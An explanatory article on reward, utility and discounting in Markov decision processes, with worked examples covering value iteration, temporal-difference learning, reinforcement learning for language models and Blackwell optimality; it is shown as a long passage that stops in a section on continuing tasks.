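# Reward and utility in sequential decision models

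## What reward and utility mean in a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, takes an action and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. It also collects rewards, which are numbers that can be positive or negative, and its task is to maximize their total over time. The model can describe problems as different as heating a vat of bacteria and playing Tetris.

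Every state in such a model has two numbers attached to it. One is the reward for being there. The other is the utility of the state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward. A state can have a low reward and a high utility, or the other way round, and people mix the two up often enough that Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts "confusing reward with value" first in a list of practical pitfalls. ("Value" is the word for utility in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards.)

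The Markov decision process (MDP) is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov (1856–1922), but it dates from the 1950s. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem by working back from the value of later states to that of earlier ones, and in 1957 he introduced the version with separate time steps and chance outcomes. In 1960 Ronald Howard, who had been working on the mailing of the Sears catalogue, added a method of improving a decision rule round by round. The credit is not quite settled. Russell and Song's slides for a Berkeley course, *Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the central equations to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953. Shapley was writing about games with several players, and readers noticed only later that an MDP is the special case with one player.

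### The parts of the model

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, uses a small grid as an example. An agent that tries to go up succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips left or right with probability 0.1 each.

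"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, suggest reading this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that matters for the future, rather than as a claim about the world. If a robot's prospects depend on its battery's charge, the state has to include that charge.

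Russell and Norvig define the reward function r on the state alone, r(s). Others define it on the state and action, r(s, a), or on the state, action and next state. Russell and Norvig note that these richer forms make some problems easier to describe but don't change anything fundamental.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. It can also give probabilities for actions, such as one half for left and one half for right. A fixed list of actions would not solve the problem, because the outcomes of actions are random and the agent may reach a state where the next action on the list makes no sense.

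When an agent follows a policy it passes through some actual sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The return is the sum of the rewards along that one sequence, with later rewards usually counting for less:

```
return = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + γ³ r(s₃) + …
```

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step from now and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps from now.

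One reason for discounting is that the total reward can be infinite when a process never ends. As Poole and Mackworth point out in *Decision Processes*, an endless run of 1s and an endless run of 100s have the same undiscounted total, infinity. If the discount factor γ is below 1 and no single reward exceeds some maximum, the return cannot exceed that maximum divided by (1 − γ). Setting γ = 1 doesn't cause this problem if the agent is sure to reach an end state eventually. Poole and Mackworth also interpret the discount factor as an interest rate or as the probability that the agent survives to the next step.

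### The utility of a state

The return belongs to one actual run, and chance can make the next run come out differently. Averaging over the possible runs gives the utility of a state s under a policy π:

```
U^π(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ],   where s₀ = s and the agent follows π
```

E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. Different policies give a state different utilities, and the highest of them is its utility under the best policy:

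```
U(s) = max over π of U^π(s)
```

In the usual discounted case with no deadline, there is always a policy that reaches this maximum from every state, so "the best policy" does not depend on the starting state. U without a superscript means the utility under that policy.

A state can have a lower reward than another state but a higher utility, as in this example with a discount factor of 0.9. State L has a reward of 5 and leads to an end state with a utility of 0. State R has a reward of 0 and leads to state G, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever.

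```
U(L) = 5 + 0.9 × 0               = 5
U(G) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …        = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10
U(R) = 0 + 0.9 × 10              = 9
```

L has the highest reward of the three states but the lowest utility. R has the lowest reward, but its utility is nearly twice L's and comes entirely from the states it leads to. G's utility of 10 is perhaps easiest to understand on the survival reading of γ. If the process has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each step, it lasts ten steps on average, and G gives a reward of 1 at each step.

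Each utility here includes the reward for being in that state. If the agent instead collected each reward on arrival, it would already have received the 5 for reaching L by the time it was in L, and the utility of L would be 0. The agent's choices would be the same, since the 5 would only appear one step earlier in the sum. But when comparing utilities from two books, it helps to check which convention each uses.

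Reward and utility also differ in larger examples. In Russell and Norvig's grid, one exit has a reward of +1, the other has a reward of −1, and each of the nine remaining squares has a reward of −0.04. Those nine squares all have different utilities, from 0.388 for a square next to the −1 exit to 0.918 for the square next to the +1 exit. In Sutton and Barto's grid, an agent moves at random, with γ = 0.9. Leaving square A gives a reward of 10, leaving square B gives a reward of 5, and both moves send the agent to another square. A has a utility of only 8.8, less than its immediate reward, because the jump from A ends near an edge, where the agent keeps bumping into the wall and being penalized. B has a utility of 5.3, slightly more than its immediate reward, because the jump from B ends on a better square.

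### The worth of an action

So far L, R and G have offered the agent nothing to decide. Suppose there is also a start state with a reward of 0, from which the action "left" leads to L and the action "right" leads to R. To compare the two, one needs the action value Q, which is the expected return from taking action a now and following the policy π from then on:

```
Q^π(s, a) = r(s) + γ × (sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) U^π(s′))
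```

When the reward also depends on the action, r(s, a) replaces r(s). Under the best policy, Q(start, left) = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and Q(start, right) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The best action is "right", so the start state has a utility of 8.1.

The advantage is the difference between the worth of an action and the worth of the state under the policy:

```
A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − U^π(s)
```

The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Under the best policy, "right" has an advantage of 0 and "left" an advantage of −3.6. No action can have a positive advantage under the best policy, because taking that action would improve on it. If the agent instead tosses a coin at the start, the start state is worth 6.3, the average of 4.5 and 8.1, and the advantages are +1.8 for "right" and −1.8 for "left". An action's advantage can therefore change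 with the policy even when the rewards and transitions stay the same.

In an example from Poole and Mackworth that adds chance, Sam decides every weekend whether to party or relax. Partying always has the higher immediate reward (10 versus 7 when Sam is healthy, 2 versus 0 when Sam is sick), but it makes illness more likely. A healthy Sam stays healthy with probability 0.7 after partying and 0.95 after relaxing. A sick Sam recovers with probability 0.1 after partying and 0.5 after relaxing. With γ = 0.8, the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick.

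| State | Action | Reward | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | party | 10 | 35.71 | 0 |
| healthy | relax | 7 | 35.10 | −0.61 |
| sick | party | 2 | 22.00 | −1.81 |
| sick | relax | 0 | 23.81 | 0 |

When Sam is healthy, partying has both the higher reward and the higher advantage, though the gap is 3 in reward and only 0.61 in advantage. When Sam is sick, partying still has the higher reward but has the lower advantage. If Sam chose by reward alone, the policy would be to party every weekend, with a utility of about 31.5 when healthy and 16.2 when sick, compared with the 35.7 and 23.8 that Sam could get under a better policy.

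### What is given and what follows

Whoever sets up the MDP chooses the reward function, and nothing in the model can show that it is wrong. Van Roy (2025), in *Objectives*, defines the MDP as states, actions and transitions only, then adds the reward function as a statement of preferences. In his Tetris example, the rules of the game fix the MDP, and several reward functions would be natural for it. Sutton and Barto similarly treat the computation of the reward as part of the agent's environment, even when it happens inside the agent's own body. They reason that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

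The rewards, transitions, discount factor and policy together determine exactly one utility for each state. This utility is usually found with the Bellman equation, which relates the utility of each state to the utilities of the states that can follow it. A person can therefore be wrong about a state's utility. Nobody can be wrong in this way when choosing the rewards, because the reward function defines them within the model, but the function may still fail to express what anybody wants.

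It follows that utilities can change while every reward stays put. Suppose G develops a leak, so that after each step there the agent has a one-in-ten chance of dropping into the end state. G is then worth about 5.26 and R about 4.74, and L, at 5, has become the better place to go. Or suppose a more thorough rearrangement, in which L leads to G, while R and G both lead straight to the end state:

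| State | Reward | Utility, original transitions | Utility, new transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5 | 5 | 5.9 |
| R | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The rewards are the same in both versions of the problem, but all three utilities differ. R is nearly the best state in the first version and worthless in the second.

A utility alone also gives little information about the rewards behind it. A state with utility 9 might give a reward of 9 and then end the process, or it might give no reward and lead to G. Telling these cases apart also requires knowing the transitions and the policy. A list of utilities is therefore a poor substitute for a list of rewards, even though both give every state a number, with higher numbers for better states.

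### One quantity under several names

Much of the confusion comes from vocabulary. Different fields named the same quantities separately, and some of the names overlap.

| | One step | One actual run | Expected, from a state onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | reward | utility of the history | utility |
| Sutton and Barto | reward | return | value |
| Poole and Mackworth | reward | return, or value | expected value |
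| Control theory | cost | total cost | cost-to-go |

Russell and Song write "value" and "utility" side by side for the expected quantity, which is accurate and probably the safest habit for a beginner. Control theorists usually minimise costs where the other fields maximise rewards, so their cost-to-go is the utility with its sign reversed. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, each stroke has a reward of −1 and a player who uses only a putter needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee has a value of −6 and a cost-to-go of 6. The utility of a history is a number for the whole sequence, and it need not be a sum of rewards.

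The economist's sense of utility is the most likely to mislead. In the theory of choice under risk, the utility of an outcome measures how much a person prefers it to other outcomes. The lecture slides *Rational Decisions* describe a standard way of measuring it. The person chooses between the outcome and a lottery that gives the best possible prize with probability p and the worst possible catastrophe otherwise, and p is adjusted until the person is indifferent. If the prize has utility 1 and the catastrophe has utility 0, the outcome has utility p. Utility in this sense is a starting point inferred from preferences, whereas the utility of a state in an MDP is the result of a calculation. Economists who study saving also often speak of the utility of a single period's consumption, which corresponds to a reward.

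The two senses overlap in how an agent can choose an action. In the theory of choice under risk, an agent should pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. An agent in an MDP can follow the same rule one step at a time if it treats the next state s′ as the outcome and U(s′) as that outcome's utility. At the start state, it then compares 5 for L with 9 for R and goes right. If it used the rewards instead, it would compare 5 with 0 and go left.

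## How utilities are computed from rewards

R's utility of 9 was easy to compute because G gives the same reward forever, so the sum has a simple formula. Most problems have no such formula. A robot may face thousands of states, random outcomes at every step, and later choices that change the utility of earlier states. The standard methods use the Bellman equation instead of adding up rewards over whole futures.

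### The Bellman equation

The first reward in a return can be split off from the rest:

```
return from s₀ = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …
               = r(s₀) + γ [ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + … ]
               = r(s₀) + γ × (return from s₁)
```

Averaging both sides over chance turns returns into utilities. For an agent that follows a fixed policy π, this gives

```
U^π(s) = r(s) + γ × (sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, π(s)) U^π(s′))
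```

The averaging relies on the Markov property. What the agent can expect from s′ onward is the same however it got there, so one number per state is enough. If the agent picks the best action in every state, the equation becomes

```
U(s) = r(s) + γ × max over a of (sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) U(s′))
```

The Bellman equation defines the utility of a state as its own reward plus the discounted expected utility of the next state, s′. The agent needs to look only one step ahead because U(s′) already includes the expected rewards that come after s′.

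G leads back to itself, so its equation is U(G) = 1 + 0.9 U(G). Solving this gives U(G) = 10 without summing an infinite series.

A problem with n states has n Bellman equations in n unknowns, the utilities of the states. If the policy is fixed, the equations are linear and can be solved with algebra. Otherwise, each equation includes a maximum over actions, which makes it nonlinear, so Russell and Norvig use repeated approximation in *Making Complex Decisions*.

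### Value iteration

Value iteration begins with a guess for every state, usually zero. It puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and takes the results as the next guesses. One round of this over all the states is a sweep. On the running example, with γ = 0.9, the sweeps go as follows:

| Sweep | L | R | G | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
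| 2 | 5 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.71 | 2.71 | 4.50 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.70 | 5.70 | 4.50 |
| 9 | 5 | 5.13 | 6.13 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.51 | 6.51 | 4.61 |
| limit | 5 | 9 | 10 | 8.10 |

After k sweeps, U(G) is 10(1 − 0.9^k) and U(R) is 9(1 − 0.9^(k−1)). R is one sweep behind because its update uses G's estimate from the previous sweep. R's estimate first exceeds 5 at the ninth sweep.

A planner that stops after eight sweeps therefore sends the agent left, for a return of 4.5 when 8.1 was available. The error comes from stopping early, not from the reward function or the discount factor. As Garg (2024) explains in *Intro to RL*, the estimate after k sweeps is the best expected return if the process ends in k more steps. After eight sweeps, R's estimate counts R's own reward of 0 and seven rewards from G. Going left would be correct if the process ended after eight steps, but this process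 has no deadline.

Value iteration converges to the true utilities if it runs long enough. When one sweep updates any two sets of guesses, the rewards are the same in both, so they cancel when the results are compared. Averaging over next states can't produce a difference larger than the largest difference between the guesses, and neither can taking the maximum over actions. The discount factor γ then multiplies the difference, so each sweep shrinks the largest difference to at most γ times what it was. This makes the sweep a "contraction". A sweep leaves the true utilities unchanged, so the distance between them and the guesses shrinks by at least this factor every time. There can be only one solution, because a sweep would leave any two solutions unchanged but would also have to shrink the difference between them.

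The same argument gives a test for when to stop. If no state's estimate changed by more than some amount in the last sweep, no estimate is off by more than γ/(1 − γ) times that amount, which is nine times at γ = 0.9. In the eighth sweep G's estimate rose by 0.48, so by this test it could be off by as much as 4.3, and it is in fact 4.3 too low. L and R are only 0.3 apart at that point. The start state's estimate stays at 4.50 from the second sweep through the ninth, so someone who watched it alone would wrongly think the computation had finished.

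The number of sweeps needed grows quickly as γ approaches 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in this example, Russell and Norvig's formula requires 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99. The agent usually needs fewer sweeps to choose well, because its choice depends only on which utility is larger. Here it goes right from the ninth sweep on, even though G's estimate is still 3.9 too low at that sweep.

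Policy iteration uses this fact. It computes the exact utilities under some policy, switches each state to the action that looks best given those utilities, and repeats until nothing changes. If the first policy goes left, the exact utilities are still 5 for L and 9 for R, and the agent switches to "right" after one round. Each round requires solving a system of linear equations, and the work of solving it exactly grows with the cube of the number of states.

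### The 4×3 grid world

Russell and Norvig's grid, with its slippery moves and its two exits, has four columns and three rows. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and a wall fills one square. With γ = 1 and a reward of −0.04 in every square but the exits, the published utilities are:

```
row 3    0.812    0.868    0.918     +1
row 2    0.762    wall     0.660     −1
row 1    0.705    0.655    0.611    0.388
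         col 1    col 2    col 3    col 4
```

The bottom square in column 3 has the most interesting choice. Going up is the short way to the +1 exit, but it leads past the −1 exit. Going left takes the agent the long way round. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, works out the expected utility of the next square for each action:

```
left:  0.8 × 0.655 + 0.1 × 0.660 + 0.1 × 0.611 = 0.6511
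up:    0.8 × 0.660 + 0.1 × 0.655 + 0.1 × 0.388 = 0.6323
```

Left wins by about 0.02. Adding the square's own reward of −0.04 to 0.6511 gives 0.611, the published utility, as the Bellman equation requires.

Such a small margin depends on the reward for each step. Russell and Norvig give ranges of that reward in which the best policy takes different forms, with the two exits and the transition probabilities fixed:

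| Reward per step | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | heads for the nearest exit, even the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | takes the short way to +1 and accepts the risk of −1 |
| −0.04 | takes the long way round from the bottom of column 3, but still runs some risk beside the −1 exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | takes no risk at all |
| above 0 | avoids both exits forever |

When the reward per step is between −0.0221 and 0, an agent beside the −1 exit repeatedly walks into the wall on the opposite side until a slip carries it up or down. Slips go sideways relative to the intended move, so this is the only move that can't take it into the exit. The table omits six other policies that are best in other ranges.

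A deadline can also change the route. An agent at the bottom of column 3 with three steps left has to go up to have any chance of reaching +1, but with a hundred steps left it has time to go left.

Attaching rewards to moves instead of squares changes the utilities but not the route. In *MDP*, Hahsler gives the −0.04 for each move rather than each square, and the move into an exit gives only the +1 or −1. Every path then includes one fewer −0.04 reward, so every utility is 0.04 higher. The start square, for example, has a utility of 0.745 instead of 0.705. Hahsler's program needed 58 sweeps. At γ = 1, the stopping test requires that the utilities not change at all, and the contraction argument no longer applies. The method still works here because a sensible policy is sure to reach an exit eventually.

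### Learning from experience

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities, which an agent in a new environment doesn't have. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming* treats reinforcement learning methods as attempts to get much the same result with less computation and without a perfect model.

The simplest approach is to run a policy many times and average the returns. Xiang's *Markov Decision Process and Reinforcement Learning* describes one trial in the grid. The agent slips back a square and needs seven moves to reach the +1 exit, collecting −0.04 seven times and then +1, so the start square gets a sample return of 0.72. The square above it, which the agent visits twice, gets samples of 0.76 and 0.84. Over many trials the averages slowly approach the utilities. Hahsler simulated the best policy 1,000 times from the start square and got an average of 0.737, which is 0.008 below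 the calculated value.

Xiang points out that averaging is slow because it treats the states as unrelated. If the agent already knows that a square is good, then a square that leads to it is probably good too. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses this relation. After each move from s to s′, the agent adjusts its estimate for s:

```
U(s) ← U(s) + α [ r(s) + γ U(s′) − U(s) ]
```

The term in brackets is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, using the state the agent reached instead of the average over possible next states. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the gap that each update closes. The rule does not include transition probabilities because more likely transitions occur more often and so produce more updates.

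Suppose an agent walks the grid's left-hand route five times without slipping, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and all estimates at zero except the exit's +1. The squares below appear in the order in which the agent crosses them, labelled by column and row:

| After trial | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) | (2,3) | (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.48 |
| 2 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
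| 3 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 4 | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 5 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

With each trial, the reward at the exit affects the estimate of a square one step further back. The start square's estimate falls for the first four trials, even though each one succeeds, and starts to rise only in the fifth.

Averaging whole returns would have raised all five squares after the first trial. But the estimates are noisy, because every chance event later in the run affects the estimate for every earlier state. Intermediate methods, such as TD(λ), pass a reward back over several steps at once with decreasing weight.

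Agents can learn action values in the same way, but the update rule determines which policy those values describe. Q-learning updates towards the value of the best action in the next state, whatever the agent does there, while SARSA, a close relative, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a task in which the shortest path runs along a cliff and the agent sometimes takes a random step to explore. Given the same rewards, Q-learning settles on the path along the edge, which is best for an agent that never takes random steps. SARSA settles on a longer path away from the edge because its estimates account for those steps.

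### Utility as a count of visits

Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993. It separates the part of a utility that comes from the rewards from the part that comes from the environment and the policy. If r and U are lists with one entry per state, and P is the table of transition probabilities under a fixed policy, then the linear Bellman equations read

```
U = r + γ P U,   so   U = (I − γP)⁻¹ r
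```

I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, and each term has a simple meaning. The entry of γᵗPᵗ for states s and s′ is the probability of being in s′ after t steps from s, discounted by t steps. The sum is therefore the expected number of discounted visits to s′. A state's utility is the number of such visits it leads to, multiplied by the reward at each state visited:

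| Starting from | Visits to L | Visits to R | Visits to G | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 × 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

An agent in R expects 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted visits to G, each with a reward of 1.

If the designer halves G's reward, the visits stay the same and R's utility drops to 4.5, with no new sweeps needed. If G develops the leak from the previous section, the reward stays the same and R's visits to G drop from 9 to 4.74. Either change makes L the better branch. A reader can tell which kind of change happened from the table of visits, but not from a list of utilities.

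The visit counts depend on the policy, though. From the start state, "right" leads to 8.1 visits to G and "left" leads to none. When a new reward function makes a different policy best, the agent has to recompute the visit counts for every state from which the new policy leads to different states.

### Language models with a single reward at the end

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang and colleagues describe its training as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic, because the next state is the old text plus the new token. The process ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. Usually every step has a reward of 0 except the last, where the reward is a score for the whole answer, such as 1 for a correct solution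 and 0 for a wrong one. Training usually sets γ = 1.

When the only reward for a model's answer is a final score, the undiscounted return from any point in the answer is that score. If the score is 1 or 0, the utility of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer if it continues as usual. Suppose this probability is 0.6 before some token and 0.2 after it. The token's reward is 0, but its advantage is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Since all rewards before the end are 0, we need utilities to tell which tokens were good.

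Methods differ in whether they estimate these utilities. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in 2022, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from partial answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, the differences from the mean are 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for the others. Every token in an answer gets the same final value, so a mistake in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that corrected it.

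| Method | Source of the comparison | States it evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, VC-PPO, VAPO | a critic network | every partial answer |
| ILQL, Q-SFT | learned action values | every choice of token |
| VinePPO | scores of fresh completions from partial answers | partial answers, without a critic |
| GRPO | mean score of a group of answers | the prompt only |
| RLOO | mean score of the other answers | the prompt only |
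| ReMax | score of one answer built from the likeliest tokens | the prompt only |

GRPO, RLOO and ReMax use only final scores, but their baselines are rough estimates of one utility, that of the prompt. According to a survey by Yang and colleagues, methods without a critic have become the default for language models, whereas value functions dominate in the rest of reinforcement learning. They give two reasons. First, trainers can restart a model from the same prompt as often as they like, so averaging many answers takes little compute. Second, the critic is typically a full-sized language model itself, which doubles the memory needed. ReMax uses half as much memory as PPO and matches its results. The case for a critic looks better for long chains of reasoning, where the survey reports clear gains from VC-PPO and VAPO.

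### Where propagation fails

All these methods work by propagating rewards, so they need a reward to start from. In the running example, an agent that learns only from experience and has never been to G has no reason to go right. If it tries left first and then always repeats what has worked best, it will collect 5 every time and never find out that R is worth 9.

Long tasks make this worse, because the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each step of a solution right with probability 0.9, it completes 50 steps without an error about once in 200 attempts. About 96% of groups of eight answers would then contain no correct answer. All the scores in such a group are 0, so it gives GRPO no training signal. Extra rewards along the way can help, but they may change what the agent aims for.

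The other weakness is that TD methods correct estimates with other estimates, so an error in one state's utility spreads to the states before it. Taking a maximum also biases estimates upward. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0 and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger of the two estimates averages +0.5, and Q-learning passes this overestimate back to earlier states.

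With a table of separate estimates, enough experience usually corrects such errors. In a neural network, however, changing one state's estimate also changes others. For example, a network might estimate the utilities of two states as w and 2w, where w is a shared parameter. All rewards are 0, so both true utilities are 0. The first state leads to the second, which leads to an end state, and γ is 0.9. If the agent learns only from moves out of the first state, each update pulls w towards 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. With α = 0.1, w grows by 8% per update and is about 2,200 times its original size after 100 updates. Learning from moves out of the second state would have pulled w back down. The example combines three things that researchers call the "deadly triad": a function with shared parameters, updates from the agent's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating.

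Critics for language models have more specific problems, two of which VC-PPO tries to fix. The first is that trainers commonly initialize the critic as a copy of the reward model, which scores finished answers. The critic has to predict the eventual score of unfinished answers, so it starts out estimating a reward when it should estimate a utility. The second problem involves λ, a parameter that PPO uses, much as TD(λ) does, to weight later prediction errors when it computes a token's advantage. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a prediction error at the final score has a weight of only 0.006 in the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier. An accurate critic would make up for this, because its predictions would already have changed at the tokens that mattered. With a poor critic, the outcome has almost no effect on the training of early tokens, and training is shortsighted in the same way as the planner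 that stopped after eight sweeps. VC-PPO trains the critic in advance on a fixed policy and uses different values of λ for the critic and the policy, while VAPO also adjusts λ to the length of the answer.

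## How the discount factor changes what an agent does

The planner that stopped after eight sweeps sent the agent left by mistake. With a lower discount factor, going left would have been correct. L is worth 5 whatever γ is, but R's utility depends on γ:

```
U(R) = 0 + γ × 1/(1 − γ) = γ/(1 − γ)
U(R) > 5   when   γ > 5(1 − γ),   that is, when   γ > 5/6
```

The agent switches from left to right when γ rises above 5/6, or about 0.833. At γ = 0.8, R is worth 4 and the agent goes left. R is worth 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, and the agent goes right in both cases. The rewards and transitions are the same in all three cases.

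Sam, who chooses every weekend between partying and relaxing, has two switching points. Solving the Bellman equations for each policy gives:

| Discount factor | Best choice when healthy | Best choice when sick |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.455 | party | party |
| 0.455 to 0.968 | party | relax |
| above 0.968 | relax | relax |

Two people who agree about every reward and probability can therefore give Sam different advice if one uses a discount factor of 0.9 and the other uses 0.98.

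### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, the number of steps that would have the same total weight if each counted in full. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. At the switching point of γ = 5/6, it is 6 steps. Taking R uses one of these steps and earns 0, and the other five, spent in G, earn a total of 5, which equals the reward for L.

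Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, the steps after the first ten carry about 35% of the total weight. A distant reward can determine what the agent does if it is large enough, but the size required grows quickly with the delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away must be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate one to count the same.

The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how often the agent acts. A robot controller that picks one action per second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 100 seconds. If an engineer speeds it up to ten actions per second without changing γ, the horizon drops to 10 seconds. Keeping the 100-second horizon would require a γ of about 0.999.

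### Reasons for discounting, and their side effects

People discount for at least four reasons, and the reasons call for different values of γ.

Keeping the sum finite is the least demanding. Any γ below 1 will do, 0.5 as well as 0.9999, so this reason can't pick out a value. (It does need the weights to shrink geometrically. Under hyperbolic discounting, where they shrink more slowly, an endless run of 1s still adds up to infinity.)

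Either impatience or the chance that the process ends can determine the discount factor γ. If a firm can earn 5% a year on its money and each step is a year, γ is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. The chance of ending is sometimes measurable. For example, a machine that fails on 1% of steps has γ = 0.99. When γ is the chance that the process continues, a larger γ also means the agent loses more if somebody switches it off.

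The fourth reason is that a lower γ limits the errors in utility that come from learning on a small sample. If an agent has seen G only a few times and overestimates its reward by 0.1, the error in G's utility is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several temporal-difference methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularization term to the quantity the method minimizes. Regularization is a standard way to stop a model from fitting the noise in its data. In the paper's experiments, the benefit depended strongly on the amount and distribution of the data and on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

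Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, similarly distinguish between γ as the decision maker's preference and γ as a device that makes an algorithm converge or reduces the variance of its estimates. But the model has only one γ, and the agent's choices depend on its value, whatever the reason for choosing it. In the running example, an engineer with little data who lowers γ to 0.8 gets steadier estimates and an agent that goes left. The estimates may be quite accurate, but they are for a different objective from the one the engineer intended.

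More than one reason for discounting can apply at once. If money loses 5% of its value per step and the process survives each step with probability 0.9, the right γ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. An engineer who models breakdowns in the transitions, as with the leak in G, and then also lowers γ to allow for them counts them twice.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, found a side effect of discounting when they trained an agent to adjust a setting of an evolutionary algorithm (a search method that mutates and recombines candidate solutions) while the algorithm is running. When run lengths differed a lot, a conventional discount factor consistently lowered performance, because the same γ covers most of a short run but only part of a long one. Setting γ = 1 fixed the problem for a variant of Q-learning, but PPO then had trouble with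 the variance of its estimates, which is one reason people lower γ.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Some tasks have no natural end and no natural discount factor, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data center. For these one can drop γ and maximize the average reward per step:

```
g^π(s) = limit, as T grows, of  E[ r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T) ] / (T + 1)
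```

In the running example, going right has an average reward of 1 and going left an average of 0. These averages would be the same even if L's reward were a million, because a finite total divided by an ever-growing number of steps approaches zero. For Sam, relaxing every weekend averages 6.36 and partying when healthy averages 6.25, so relaxing, the policy in the bottom row of the table, is best under the average-reward criterion.

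Ignoring everything that happens in finite time also produces ties that look wrong. In the version where G leaks, the agent eventually reaches the end state on either branch, so both branches have an average reward of 0. Yet the expected total reward before the end is 10 for going right and only 5 for going left.

Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, breaks such ties. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every γ from some threshold below 1 up to 1. With the leak, R is worth γ/(1 − 0.9γ), which exceeds 5 for every γ above 10/11. Going right is therefore Blackwell-optimal, although it only ties on average reward. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward, but the tie shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

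Such a policy always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Grand-Clément and Petrik summarize the proof. The utilities under a fixed policy solve a system of linear equations, so each one is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between the utilities of a state under two policies is then also such a ratio, and unless it is zero everywhere, it can cross zero only finitely many times. In the running example the difference between R and L is

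```
γ/(1 − γ) − 5 = (6γ − 5)/(1 − γ)
```

which crosses zero once, at 5/6. There are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many states, so among all the crossings there is a last one, and it lies below 1. Above it the ranking of policies never changes again.

The threshold can be hard to find. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a value above which every policy that is best for the discounted problem is also Blackwell-optimal. It is 5/6 in the running example, 10/11 with the leak and about 0.968 for Sam. They prove that it exists in every finite MDP and derive an upper bound on it from the rewards and transition probabilities when these are rational. Anyone who knows the whole model can then choose a γ above the bound and use ordinary methods such as value iteration, though this takes more sweeps.

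### The dispute over continuing tasks

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that, in tasks that never end, discounting doesn't define a goal once the agent has to use an approximation such as a neural network. An optimization problem needs a single number for each candidate, so that any two can be compared. Under the discounted criterion, a policy is best if it has the highest utility in every state. If the agent uses a table with a separate entry for each state, some policy always meets this standard. But a network with shared parameters can't represent every policy, and the ones it can represent may each be better in some states and worse in others.

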